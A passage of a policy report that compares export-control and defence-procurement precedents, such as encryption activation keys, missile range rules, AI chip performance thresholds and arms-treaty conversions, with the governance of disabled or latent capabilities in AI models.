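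The first definition had a loophole. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) explains that the exemption was meant for equipment that needs something like a licence key, securely kept and tied to that equipment. However, the wording did not explicitly rule out some ways a manufacturer could get round the controls, which the notice doesn't describe. The present definition prevents a manufacturer from, for example, using a single key for every unit in a product line. The amendments changed the definition, the exemption and all three paragraphs on the means of activation to close the loophole.

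| Wassenaar decision | US rule published | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 20 May 2011 | Exempted locked products and added paragraphs on the means of activation |
| December 2014 | 21 May 2015 | Closed the loophole in the definition |
| December 2016 | 15 August 2017 | Moved the exemption into the main text of 5A002.a |

The third change mostly reworded the rule. Until 2017, the entry covered encryption products in general, and a note exempted the locked ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) deleted the note and limited the entry to encryption usable without cryptographic activation. In later guidance, the Bureau confirmed that the same products were still exempt and specified that the entry covers products whose encryption the customer has already activated.

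In 2018, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement rewrote the paragraph on the means of activation around a new term, "cryptographic activation token", according to the Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2018 Lists*. The definition of activation has also changed. An older version, given in the bureau's sheet on License Exception ENC, required a "secure mechanism", so a product with an insecure lock counted as usable without activation. The definition in force in August 2026 no longer contains the word "secure", and the bureau's guidance lists products with an insecure form of activation among those that 5A002.a covers. The product is covered under both definitions, but an insecure key now counts as a form of activation, which may make it easier to control the key as well.

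### A firewall before and after its key

Suppose an American company makes a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which lets offices exchange encrypted data over the public internet. It ships 200 of these firewalls, with the VPN locked, to a bank in a country not on the favoured list. The locked firewalls filter the bank's traffic but can't encrypt it, and no other strong encryption is running on them. If the lock is secure, 5A002.a does not cover them when they cross the border.

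Six months later, the bank asks for the VPN. The company has already submitted its classification request for the activation mechanism and waited 30 days. It checks who the bank is and where the firewalls are, creates a key that works only for this customer, and sends it. Sending the key is itself an export, which the company makes under License Exception ENC. Once the bank's engineers enter the key, the firewalls become controlled encryption products, even though they haven't moved. If the bank later sends a firewall to a branch in another country, it will be re-exporting a controlled item.

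Two firewalls of the same model can therefore have different classifications on the same day. In the terms this report uses for AI models, officials classify the configuration and also control the unlock.

Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, runs a very similar system. Cisco's *License for export-controlled functionality* gives instructions to customers who manage their firewalls through its cloud service. The locked features include VPNs and the strongly encrypted connections that administrators use to control a device remotely.

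To unlock export-controlled functions, the customer creates a registration token on Cisco's licensing site, a code that links products to the customer's account. Cisco decides which customers see an option to allow these functions on products registered with the token. Those who see it tick it, create the token and register the management software. Other customers have to contact their Cisco representative. Cisco says a customer may qualify for one of these two routes or for neither.

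A customer who forgets to tick the option must cancel the registration and start again with a new token. Firewalls that the customer registered before turning on strong encryption must restart before they can use it. The permission then lasts indefinitely without a subscription, so Cisco has no renewal date at which to review who is using the encryption, although it could presumably check in other ways.

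These instructions show how a maker can keep a function turned off across many devices, but they don't show how the law classifies any particular Cisco firewall. The classification depends on whether the firewall has other strong encryption running and on how securely the function is locked.

### Products with a hole for encryption

Cryptographic activation concerns encryption that the maker built into the product. An older US rule also dealt with products in which the maker had only left a place for encryption. The 2000 *Questions and Answers* calls this place an open cryptographic interface, through which customers or other parties can insert their own encryption without help from the manufacturer or its agents. It also calls such a product "crypto-with-a-hole".

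An email program may have no encryption but accept plug-ins that process each message before it goes out. A customer can then write a plug-in that encrypts the messages without the maker knowing. The program contains no disabled function to unlock, so the equivalent in an AI model would be an added capability. Even so, the program could come under the encryption controls because customers can use plug-ins to add encryption.

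The maker could avoid this by closing the interface. One way was to have the program accept only plug-ins with the maker's digital signature. Another was static binding, which fixes the encryption permanently into the program when the maker builds it. In both cases, outsiders could no longer add encryption without the maker's help.

Closing the interface made a product much easier to export. According to the *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers*, from October 2000 License Exception ENC was available for all commercial encryption products without an open interface. Products with an open interface could use the exception only for customers in the European Union's then 15 member states and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Poland.

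An email program with no encryption could thus face tighter limits than one with plenty. This makes more sense if officials care about who can take the last step towards working encryption, rather than what a product contains. The maker of a closed product could refuse to sign a plug-in, but the maker of an open one had given up that choice by the time the product shipped.

A rule about what customers might add to a product needs a limit, because people can install encryption software on almost any computer they own. The 2000 rule covered only products with an interface that let outsiders insert encryption, though other export rules are based on what an item could do, regardless of limits on its use.

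### What the maker has to know and control

The exemption for locked encryption suits a function that is separate from the rest of the product. A firewall filters traffic the same way whether or not its VPN is running, so the maker can lock just the VPN. Officials can also estimate the encryption's strength from the length of its key, without testing it. They relied on this in 2000, when they let an exporter raise a reviewed product's key from 56 bits to 168 without another review. The exporter only had to certify the increase in a letter and leave the rest of the encryption unchanged.

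The maker must also know that the function exists, because a company can't lock a feature it hasn't noticed or describe it in a classification request. This is rarely a problem with encryption, which engineers have to write or buy, but AI developers often don't know about a model's latent capabilities.

Finally, the encryption has to stay off until the maker acts. Suppose a technician discovers that the firewall's repair mode runs the VPN without a key. The maker never intended this, but the encryption was always usable without activation, so on a plain reading 5A002.a covered the firewall from the day it shipped. The maker can fix the fault in new units and offer an update for the old ones, but it may not be able to make customers install it.

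Even when the lock works, the system relies on a manufacturer that earns money by opening it. A manufacturer could use the loophole in the first definition, so the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had reason not to rely on good faith alone. Controlling the key gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful, because each key it sends abroad is a controlled export and it can be held to account for it.

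## Export rules that count the most an item could do

Export officials classify missiles, drones and AI chips by the most the hardware could do, even if its owner never plans to use it that way. They can, however, leave a locked firewall off the encryption list until its maker issues a key. Some of the rules for missiles, drones and chips also make an exception for a good enough lock, and some control the software that would raise an item's performance later.

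### Range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of governments that coordinate export controls on rockets and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest class, Category I, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km.

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight, measured over the ground. Officials calculate it from the design, assuming full tanks and no wind. For a drone, they assume a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. They disregard "operational restrictions, limitations imposed by telemetry, data links or other external constraints". The European Union's control list uses the same version of the Annex, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation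 (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

Drone operators most often quote range as the distance a drone can fly out and still return safely, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. US rules on military equipment instead use nearly the same definition as the MTCR, so a drone whose operators quote a range of 400 km may have a legal range of about 800 km.

Suppose a company makes a survey drone that can weigh up to 2,000 kg at take-off. The airframe and engine weigh 1,200 kg, and the drone carries 400 kg of fuel and 400 kg of cameras. It burns half a kilogram of fuel per kilometre, so it can fly 800 km one way. Its radio link reaches only 150 km, and the brochure gives that as the range. The brochure's figures put the drone below both limits, but officials ignore the radio link, because a buyer could replace it, and count the drone's range as 800 km.

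The payload is still under 500 kg, but the Annex requires governments to consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload by replacing some of the fuel with cargo.

| Load | Payload | Fuel | One-way range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 400 kg | 400 kg | 800 km |
| 100 kg of fuel replaced with cargo | 500 kg | 300 kg | 600 km |
| 250 kg of fuel replaced with cargo | 650 kg | 150 kg | 300 km |

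The second and third loads meet both limits, so the drone belongs in Category I. This assumes the airframe has the room and strength for the extra cargo. If it could hold only 450 kg, the drone would fall into the less strict Category II, which covers drones with a range of at least 300 km whatever they carry.

The company can't lower the payload figure by filling the drone with cameras, because payload means all mass that isn't used to keep the drone flying. That includes a recovery parachute, if someone could remove it without weakening the structure.

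It is less clear how officials should treat autopilot software that prevents flight beyond 290 km. A small fuel tank reduces the range counted under the rules because it is part of the design, but a weak radio link does not. The software is also part of the design, but an owner might remove it without changing the airframe. Officials would have good reason to ignore the software limit unless it was very hard to remove.

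### A chip's theoretical maximum

US controls on AI chips, in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The industry counts this as two operations. TechRadar's *TOPS explained* gives the usual way to work out a chip's top speed, which is to double the number of units that do this arithmetic and multiply by the clock frequency. TPP then multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers:

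TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

If a chip gets different totals with numbers of different lengths, the highest total counts.

In a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed how it handles American companies' applications for licences to sell chips to China and Macau. It used to presume refusal, but now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) adds that the sale must meet further conditions and must not involve a restricted user or use.

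One of the bureau's examples is the MI325X, made by the American company AMD. AMD gives its theoretical peak with 8-bit numbers as 2.6 petaflops, or 2,600 trillion operations per second. That figure already includes the doubling, so the TPP is 2,600 × 8, or about 20,800. This is 1% below the limit, which a peak of 2,625 trillion would have reached.

Users get less than a chip's theoretical peak because no real program keeps every part of the chip busy all the time, but the rule ignores the difference. An older rule for whole computers works the same way. The UK Government's *UK Export Control List* (2025), which shares most of its entry numbers with the US list, rates each processor at its "maximum value theoretically possible". It also counts a computer as able to do several operations at once if the maker claims this in a manual or brochure.

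Parts of a chip that the maker has switched off are harder to deal with. Suppose a chip has 800,000 arithmetic units that each complete two billion steps per second with 8-bit numbers, giving it a total processing performance (TPP) of 25,600. The maker then uses firmware, the chip's built-in software, to turn off a quarter of the units. The chip qualifies for case-by-case review if officials count only the active units, which gives a TPP of 19,200, but not if they count all of them.

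Entry 3A090 has no separate rule for disabled units, so whether they count depends on what "theoretically possible" means. Firmware that a buyer could replace shouldn't lower the total, since all 800,000 units would still be available to anyone who replaced it. The original 2022 version of the entry was more explicit about one such setting, covering chips that had a fast enough connection to other chips or that someone could program to have one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that paragraph with simpler thresholds.

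Units that the factory permanently disables seem not to count. AMD builds each of the MI325X's eight computing sections with 40 compute units but disables two per section to allow for manufacturing faults. Counting the disabled units would raise the chip's TPP to about 21,900, which is over the limit, yet the bureau lists the chip among those below it. The UK Government's list also allows for permanence in its general electronics entry. Certain chips that the maker has "unalterably programmed" for a specific job in another piece of equipment take that equipment's classification.

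### How much a buyer could add

A rule based on the most an item could do needs a limit on what officials assume the buyer might add to it. For computers, the limit depends on how the processors are connected. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced the present measure, adjusted peak performance. Exporters add up the performance of processors that share memory, but not of those linked only by an ordinary network. A thousand office computers on one network therefore don't count as a supercomputer, although their owner could divide a large calculation among them.

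A 2022 US rule, quoted by KPMG, defines a supercomputer by the combined theoretical maximum computing performance of a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a few houses. For AI chips, licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in the item they are exporting, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A server with eight MI325X chips would have a total TPP of about 166,400.

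Other entries allow for parts that the buyer could easily fit. The UK Government rates machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids) by their output with the largest compatible vessel, even if the maker supplied a smaller one. For certain spray dryers, it counts what the machine can do "with existing fittings or by minimal modification". This wording goes further than the others because it covers a machine that someone would have to alter, though not one that they would have to rebuild. Whether an alteration is minimal is a matter of judgement.

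The MTCR also classifies a system by what a buyer could take out of it. A system that contains a Category I item, such as a rocket stage, is itself in Category I unless nobody could separate, remove or copy that item.

### Controls on the upgrade

Machine tools show how officials can control an upgrade as well as the hardware. An axis is a direction in which the tool or workpiece of a computer-controlled machine can move or turn. A machine that moves five axes at once can cut complicated curved surfaces, such as propeller blades, that are much harder to make with three. Entry 2B001, which controls the machines themselves, covers tools that, by the maker's specification, "can be equipped with" computer control, even if they are supplied without it.

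Entry 2D002 covers software that lets a controller coordinate more than four axes at the same time along a path. It applies "even when residing in an electronic device", so an exporter can't avoid the entry by installing the software before shipping the controller. The entry exempts the minimum software needed to run a product outside this part of the list, if the two are exported together.

The German company Beckhoff sells an export version of its machine-control software that can run up to 64 axes but coordinate at most four of them along a path. A customer with suitable hardware could replace it with a version that coordinates five, giving the controller a new ability without new parts. 2D002 controls that second version. The maker can therefore supply a limited machine under lighter rules, but it can't later email the five-axis version without considering whether it needs a licence.

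The rule for frequency changers is closer to the one for encryption keys. These devices set the speed of electric motors, including those in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Entry 3A225 covers ones that deliver at least 40 volt-amperes of multiphase power at 600 hertz or more and hold the frequency to within 0.2%. Suppose a device could run at 1,000 hertz but has software that holds it to 590. The UK Government's list exempts it if the owner can lift the limit only in one of three ways:

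- by returning the device to its manufacturer
- by installing software that entry 3D225 controls
- by entering a code or key that entry 3E225 controls

The rules count an item's maximum performance unless the last step needed to reach it is itself export-controlled. If the owner could change the limit in a settings menu, this exemption would not apply. Entry 3A090 has no such exemption for AI chips, so a chipmaker can't rely on a software lock and an export-controlled key to sell a fast chip as a slow one.

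Exported items also need software updates after a sale, and governments don't want to license every repair. Under the MTCR's rules, approval to export an item also covers later software that fixes defects in it, as long as the software does not otherwise improve what the item can do. This is a sensible limit, though a supplier may not always know whether an update meets it. For example, a correction to a drone's fuel control might also extend its range.

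### A camera that stops working when someone removes it

Thermal cameras form images from heat, which helps drivers see pedestrians at night and soldiers find targets. Export control entry 6A003 covers many of them but exempts some made for cars. The main risk is that someone will buy a car for its camera, or buy the camera as a spare part, and use it for military purposes.

To qualify for the exemption, the camera must serve only to help the driver operate the vehicle safely. It must work only in the vehicle it was intended for, which must weigh less than 4.5 tonnes, or in an authorised maintenance facility. It must also contain an "active mechanism" that disables it once somebody takes it out of the vehicle. Its sensor may be as good as one in a controlled camera, so the exemption depends on the camera's harmless use and on the lock that disables it elsewhere.

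Other exemptions in the entry use similar locks. One covers cameras with a part that limits their sensitivity to certain wavelengths. The maker must design the limiter so that nobody can remove or modify it, and must add a second mechanism that disables the camera if somebody removes it anyway. Another covers cameras that can't output a viewable picture, provided the sensor permanently stops working when taken out.

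These locks differ from encryption activation because they have no legitimate key. The maker of a car camera never needs to let it work outside the car. This makes the lock easier to trust, since nobody has to decide who should get a key or keep the keys from leaking. As with encryption, though, the exemption doesn't specify how secure the lock must be.

Many thermal cameras are exempt if they produce no more than nine images per second, a rate that makes fast-moving targets hard to follow. This exemption doesn't mention an active mechanism. However, the intended use can bring the control back. According to the eCFR, the official online copy of US regulations, an exporter still needs a licence if these slow cameras will go into certain military products, except in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

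### Three legal tests

Whether a rule counts an item's full potential often depends on a few words. The MTCR defines three tests, from narrowest to broadest.

| Wording | What meets the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | An item whose unique properties leave it with no other function or use | A part that works only in a missile |
| "Designed or modified" | An item that development or alteration has made fit for the purpose, even if it has other uses | A titanium-coated pump made for a missile, which could also move other corrosive liquids |
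| "Capable of" or "usable in" | An item that suits the purpose, even if nobody configured it for that purpose | Any memory circuit built to military specifications, which could work in a guidance system |

An exporter can escape the first test fairly easily, by finding just one genuine alternative use. The second test depends on the item's history, so two identical pumps could be classified differently if only one maker intended its pump for missiles. The third test, which Category I applies to complete rockets and drones, does not depend on history or intention.

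A general-purpose AI model that can break into computer networks would not meet the first test, because it also has other uses, such as writing letters. It would meet the second if somebody had fine-tuned it for attacks, and the third as soon as it was good enough at them, whether or not anyone had trained it to be. The third test includes latent capability in principle, but an official could apply it only after somebody had found the capability.

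Narrow wording can widen a control when it appears in an exemption. The car-camera exemption covers only cameras "specially designed" for cars, so reading the phrase strictly would exempt fewer cameras and control more. The phrase also has different meanings in different laws. US export regulations define it considerably more broadly than the MTCR does, so an exporter can't assume that an item outside the MTCR's test is also outside the American one.

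### The complaint that these rules catch too much

Rules that count the most an item could do also control many things that nobody will misuse. The survey drone's owner may only want to map forests within 150 km, but the drone is in the same category as a cruise missile. The MTCR (2017) accepts in its handbook that most of the equipment, materials and technology in Category II have uses other than delivering weapons of mass destruction. Makers of these goods have to pay for licence applications and wait for decisions, and may lose sales to competitors in countries with looser rules.

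The usual defense of these rules is that a listing leads to a review, and officials can approve the sale once they know who the buyer is. The MTCR gives its members more flexibility over Category II than over Category I. Officials also have a good reason to ignore limits that the buyer controls, because a promise to fly only 150 km is worth little once the drone is abroad. A maximum based on the design doesn't change when someone edits a setting, so officials don't have to reclassify the item each time.

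This answer works better for Category II than for Category I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that there is a strong presumption that governments will refuse Category I exports. For the maker of the survey drone, such a review is close to a ban.

Governments can also change the rules when ordinary products reach the thresholds. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* adjusted the licence requirements for some cameras, partly because they were commercially available worldwide. It also added controls on certain cameras that the main entries did not cover.

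Commercial pressure can influence such changes too. In July 2020, the United States began treating some Category I drones with top speeds below 800 km/h as Category II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the change was made partly to increase sales. The drones could still carry 500 kg for 300 km, but American officials no longer had to presume refusal when reviewing their export.

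## Defence purchases: equipment built for functions it does not yet have

Armed forces often pay extra for equipment they can add to later, although export officials treat a buyer's ability to add to an item as a risk. A navy may keep a destroyer for 30 years and can't know which missiles it will need by the end. So it leaves room on the ship for another weapon and decides later whether to buy one.

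### Fitted for but not with

British officials describe a ship designed to take a weapon it does not yet carry as "fitted for but not with" that weapon. UK Defence Journal's *Minister calls for Royal Navy warships to be more lethal* reports that the First Sea Lord, the head of the Royal Navy, used the phrase about the Type 31 frigate. The frigate would be ready for the Mk 41, an American missile launcher, but would not carry it at first.

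A navy can call a ship "fitted for" a missile launcher whether the shipbuilder has provided everything the launcher needs or only a hole in the deck. The structure underneath has to bear the launcher's weight and the force of a launch, and the ship has to stay stable with the extra load. The launcher also needs power, cooling and cables to the combat management system, the software that tracks targets and assigns weapons to them. That software needs an interface for firing the new missile.

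Installing the weapon later adds a capability rather than enabling a disabled function, because the ship has no launcher to switch on. When the navy accepts the ship, nobody can test how it performs with the missile. Inspectors can check at most the space, the power supply and the connections.

### What the Type 45 left for later

Britain's six Type 45 destroyers protect other ships from air attack. According to the National Audit Office's *Providing Anti-Air Warfare Capability* (2009), the Ministry of Defence set nine key requirements for them. One was that the ship "shall be able to be upgraded" with new capabilities. Most of the others were numerical, such as carrying at least 30 troops or travelling at least 3,000 nautical miles. The upgrade requirement had no number, so a ship could meet it without anyone settling how much a later upgrade would cost.

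The ministry always planned to install some equipment after the first ship, HMS Daring, entered service. It left out seven communications and information systems, so the ship would be less able to share information with other forces. It also left out the Co-operative Engagement Capability (CEC), an American system that combines the radar pictures of several ships.

| Later addition | Expected cost | Timing |
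|---|---|---|
| Seven communications and information systems | About £55 million for initial integration | After the first ship entered service |
| CEC | £85 million to £125 million to buy, and £80 million to £120 million to support | Planned for 2014 |
| 24 Sea Ceptor air-defence missiles per ship | Part of a £500 million package | First ship due in 2026, last in 2032 |

In 2004, the ministry cut the planned fleet from 12 destroyers to eight, partly because it expected CEC to make each ship more useful. It later cut the number to six. In 2012, it decided not to buy CEC, so the ships never received the function that had partly justified the 2004 cut.

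The Sea Ceptor missiles are going into space that the builders of the Type 45 destroyers reserved in front of the existing launcher. The Royal Navy's *Destroyers’ firepower enhanced with addition of Sea Ceptor* (2021) notes that sailors often used this space as a gym. The UK government says the new silo will raise each ship's capacity from 48 missiles to 72. Shephard Media's *CAMM integration to boost Type 45 missile arsenal by half* reports that the work also includes an upgraded command-and-control system, which has to work with Sea Ceptor for the first time.

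The £500 million works out at about £83 million per ship, which overstates the cost of installing missiles in the gym space because the package also covers renewing the destroyers' existing missiles. In April 2026, a minister told Parliament that the first installation, on HMS Defender, would finish late that summer. UK Defence Journal's *British warship set for huge firepower upgrade this summer* reports that the navy was fitting the missiles during a major refit of the ship's propulsion. The reserved space saved the navy from redesigning the front of the ship, but the upgrade still took five years from contract to first installation.

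### When the room turns out to be too small

Britain's two aircraft carriers show how buyers can misjudge an upgrade. The government ordered them for jets that take off from a short runway and land vertically. In 2010, it decided to add catapults and arrestor wires to one of them so that it could carry a different version of the F-35 fighter, but it reversed the decision in 2012.

According to the UK government's *Oral statement on carrier strike capability*, the estimated cost of the conversion rose from £950 million to about £2 billion in 17 months. The National Audit Office gave a lower starting figure of £800 million. The ships make no steam, so they would have needed a new electromagnetic catapult, which proved harder to fit than the ministry had expected. Converting the other carrier, whose construction was further along, would have cost even more.

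The ministry dropped the conversion because of cost and delay, not because engineers had found it impossible, so The Register's *The truth on the Navy carrier debacle?* (2013) went too far in accusing the industry of selling "adaptable" ships that couldn't be adapted. But a claim that a ship is adaptable is of little use unless it includes what the conversion would cost and when it would be finished. The ministry expected to write off £74 million, and the National Audit Office's *Carrier Strike* warned that the loss could have been ten times higher if ministers had dropped the conversion after May 2012.

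### Baselines and change proposals

To judge whether an upgrade changes what they accepted, officials need an exact record of the original. Engineers call this a configuration baseline, an approved description of the equipment that they use to measure later changes. American programmes usually keep three:

- The functional baseline describes what the whole system must do, such as tracking 1,000 aircraft and missiles at once.
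- The allocated baseline divides that work between the parts, such as the radar and the computers.
- The product baseline records what the maker will build, down to drawings, part numbers and software versions.

A supplier that wants to depart from the baseline submits an engineering change proposal, in which it describes the change and estimates the effect on cost, performance, safety, connected equipment, spare parts and units already in service. A board that includes engineers and user representatives then decides whether to approve an important change. The supplier can usually make minor changes, such as correcting a drawing, with much less scrutiny.

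The board also has to decide what to test again. Engineers start with the part that changed and trace everything that depends on it. They then repeat some earlier tests to see whether the change broke something that used to work, which they call regression testing. For a destroyer already in service, the results might look like this:

| Change | Likely retesting |
|---|---|
| A bolt of the same size and strength from another factory | Inspection of the bolt and its certificates |
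| A new radio with the same functions | Tests of power, connections and interference with other equipment |
| New combat management software | Repeated laboratory tests, then sea trials if it affects how the ship finds or attacks targets |
| A new missile and launcher | Tests of structure, stability and software, then live firings |

How much testing a change needs depends on whether it affects a function that somebody relied on when accepting the ship. The amount of new material is a poor guide. Replacing a hundred tonnes of steel with identical steel may need only inspections, while one altered line of software could stop every missile from firing. Engineers can judge a change this way only if they know which parts depend on which, and they know this much better for a destroyer's cables than anybody does for a neural network's weights.

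### How acceptance goes wrong

Acceptance is the process by which a defence ministry confirms that equipment meets its users' needs. British officials traditionally decided first whether the supplier had fulfilled the contract, then whether the armed forces could use the equipment. The National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) examined major purchases over five years and found that only 40% fully met the military requirement when the ministry accepted them from the supplier.

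In about half of the remaining cases, the ministry granted a concession, which released the supplier from fixing the fault. In the other half, it accepted the equipment on the condition that the supplier would fix the fault at its own expense. Suppliers did not always do so, and some of these conditions later became concessions. The auditors also warned that putting equipment into service early can weaken the ministry's negotiating position.

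Some of the problems originated in the contracts. In a third of the cases, the contract's tests did not fully reflect the military requirement, so a supplier could pass them and still deliver equipment that did not meet it. Ninety per cent of projects ran further trials before the equipment entered service, and problems emerged in 40% of those trials.

The ministry test-fired the Type 45 destroyer's main missile system from a barge off the south of France. It planned to put HMS Daring, a Type 45, into service in December 2009 but not to fire a missile from any ship of the class until late 2010. Officials believed they could use the system in an emergency before then. The barge firings were good evidence about the missiles but weaker evidence about how the system would work with the rest of the ship.

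The engines were a bigger problem, because extra space for missiles is of little use on a ship that loses power. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Restoring the Fleet* (2016) reported serious and repeated power failures, which it attributed to faults in specification, design and testing. All six ships needed an engine refit at taxpayers' expense.

Because of failures like these, operational testers ask for production-representative equipment, built with the same parts, software and methods as the units the troops will receive. Senior engineers may have assembled a prototype by hand and may know how to work around its faults, while the factory version may have cheaper parts or newer software, and its users will have ordinary training. US law generally prevents a major weapons programme from going beyond a low initial rate of production until it has completed operational testing, which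 can't rely on computer simulation alone and must have typical military users try the equipment under realistic combat conditions.

This rule ties the test to a configuration people will use. It doesn't help much with a function the buyer will add ten years later, which needs its own test once it exists.

### Taking functions out for foreign buyers

American companies sell many weapons to allied governments, sometimes without the most sensitive functions. If engineers consider exports only after finishing the design, they may have to rebuild a radar or rewrite its software to remove a sensitive function. In 2011, Congress created a pilot programme for defense exportability features, which lets the Pentagon plan for export versions during research and development.

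The programme covers systems that the Pentagon selects. Its engineers and contractors identify the technology that needs protection and design a version that other countries can buy. The contractor normally pays half the cost, though the Secretary of Defense can set a different share for a good reason. The work consists mainly of giving the export version less capability than the American one and adding anti-tamper protection, which makes it harder for a buyer to extract or alter the technology inside. For example, designers can encrypt the software or have a device erase its memory when someone opens the case.

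Suppose a radar has a secret mode for detecting stealth aircraft. If the mode runs on its own circuit card, the maker can leave out the card, and the buyer gets an empty slot. If the mode is software, the maker can remove that code from the export version, though a skilled buyer might write a replacement because the antenna is the same. Shipping the full software with the mode switched off is cheaper, since every customer gets the same product, but the anti-tamper protection has to hold for as long as the buyer has the radar.

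A dangerous skill in a language model is rarely a separate part that can be removed like a card from a radar. A developer that wants to sell a weaker version therefore often has to disable the skill instead, which puts the developer in the same position as the maker of the third radar.

In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that programme managers had trouble deciding which technologies were critical enough to need anti-tamper protection. Some also faced higher costs or delays, particularly when they added protection to a system already in design or production. In 2008, the auditors found that the Pentagon still lacked department-wide direction on how to carry out its anti-tamper policy. Both audits support the exportability programme's aim of starting early, but they came before the programme and so can't show whether it has worked.

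### The launchers at Aegis Ashore

An ally that buys a radar with a missing function has some reason to trust the seller. Russia and the United States, with much less trust between them, have twice argued over whether a weapon really lacked a function.

The first dispute concerned the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, along with their launchers. The treaty did not restrict missiles on ships. American warships use the Mk 41 launcher for both air-defence missiles and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly well over 1,000 km. The United States installed Mk 41 launchers on land in Romania, and later in Poland, as part of a missile-defence system called Aegis Ashore.

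Russia argued that the Aegis Ashore sites broke the treaty because a launcher that could fire Tomahawks from a ship could also fire them from the ground. The United States replied that the land launcher shared some structural parts with the ship's launcher but was not the same. It said Aegis Ashore lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch a Tomahawk. It also pointed to its agreements with the host countries, which limited the sites to defence.

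Under the treaty, once either side tested a launcher with a banned type of missile, every launcher of that type counted as tested. The argument therefore depended heavily on whether the land and sea versions were the same type. Inspectors could not help settle it, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, years before the Romanian site opened.

The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. On 18 August, it fired a Tomahawk from a ground-based Mk 41 launcher at San Nicolas Island in California, and the missile flew more than 500 km. The Pentagon confirmed the type of launcher but said the tested system differed from Aegis Ashore. President Putin said the Romanian and Polish sites could now fire Tomahawks after a software change.

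The test broke no treaty, since the INF Treaty no longer applied. It showed that a Mk 41 on land could fire a Tomahawk, which made the American position harder to defend. But it did not show that the Romanian site lacked only software. If the site also lacked hardware, as the United States said, engineers would have had to install it first. Neither government published enough evidence for outsiders to tell how much work that would take.

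In early 2022, the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the sites held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Such visits would have shown only which missiles were present that day, whereas Russia's original complaint was about what the launchers could fire.

### Converted submarines and bombers

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each have up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (US State Department, *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, 2025). The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers and quickly filling them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

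A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by making it unable to carry nuclear weapons. The United States did this with 56 launch tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines, and with 41 B-52H bombers. In *New START controversies* (2018), the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig explains that the Americans removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the covers shut. He understood that the bomber conversion mainly involved the socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft.

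Russia objected in February 2018 that it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. It also objected to four American training silos, which the United States had left out of the count because they were replicas that couldn't launch a missile. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, and the disputed items would have brought the total to 901.

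The Americans answered that the treaty did not require a conversion to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes remained disabled. Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point, and suggested that the Americans pour concrete into the tubes. He softened this view after reading the treaty's list of approved procedures, which allowed a country to remove a gas generator instead. But the treaty also required that the other side be able to confirm the result. If the other side had doubts, the country doing the conversion had to give a demonstration, though the treaty did not require the demonstration to be convincing.

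Later American statements supported Russia's claim that the bomber conversions were easy to reverse. Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, reported the Air Force's estimate for about 30 aircraft, or about $150,000 each. Russia's figure of 41 probably includes aircraft in storage. An official called the work "relatively easy". These statements show that the conversions would have done little to slow a decision to rearm the aircraft. They don't prove that the United States broke the treaty, because it had never claimed that the conversions were permanent.

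The United States had gone further with another bomber, the B-1B. Engineers welded a metal sleeve into the fittings that would have held cruise missiles and removed the connectors that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons. Russia did not include the B-1B in its 2018 objections.

| Equipment | Evidence that the function was absent | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|
| B-1B bombers | Welded fittings and missing connectors | No objection in 2018 |
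| Trident tubes | Missing gas generators and bolted covers, open to inspection | Could not confirm the conversion |
| B-52H bombers | Removed nuclear equipment, open to inspection | Could not confirm the conversion |
| Aegis Ashore launchers | American statements about missing software and equipment | Rejected the statements |

Russia was most willing to accept physical changes that could be reversed only by cutting something out or rebuilding it. Missing parts were weaker evidence, because inspectors couldn't know whether spares were in a warehouse. Assurances about software were weaker still, because Russia had no way to check them. Politics also affected these judgements, and a government that wanted a dispute could have found fault with almost any proof.

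Visible differences have a more limited use. Under an earlier agreement, SALT II, the United States added curved panels where the wings met the body on B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could tell them from other B-52s. The panels identified the aircraft that the United States had declared as missile carriers, but did not prevent the others from carrying missiles.

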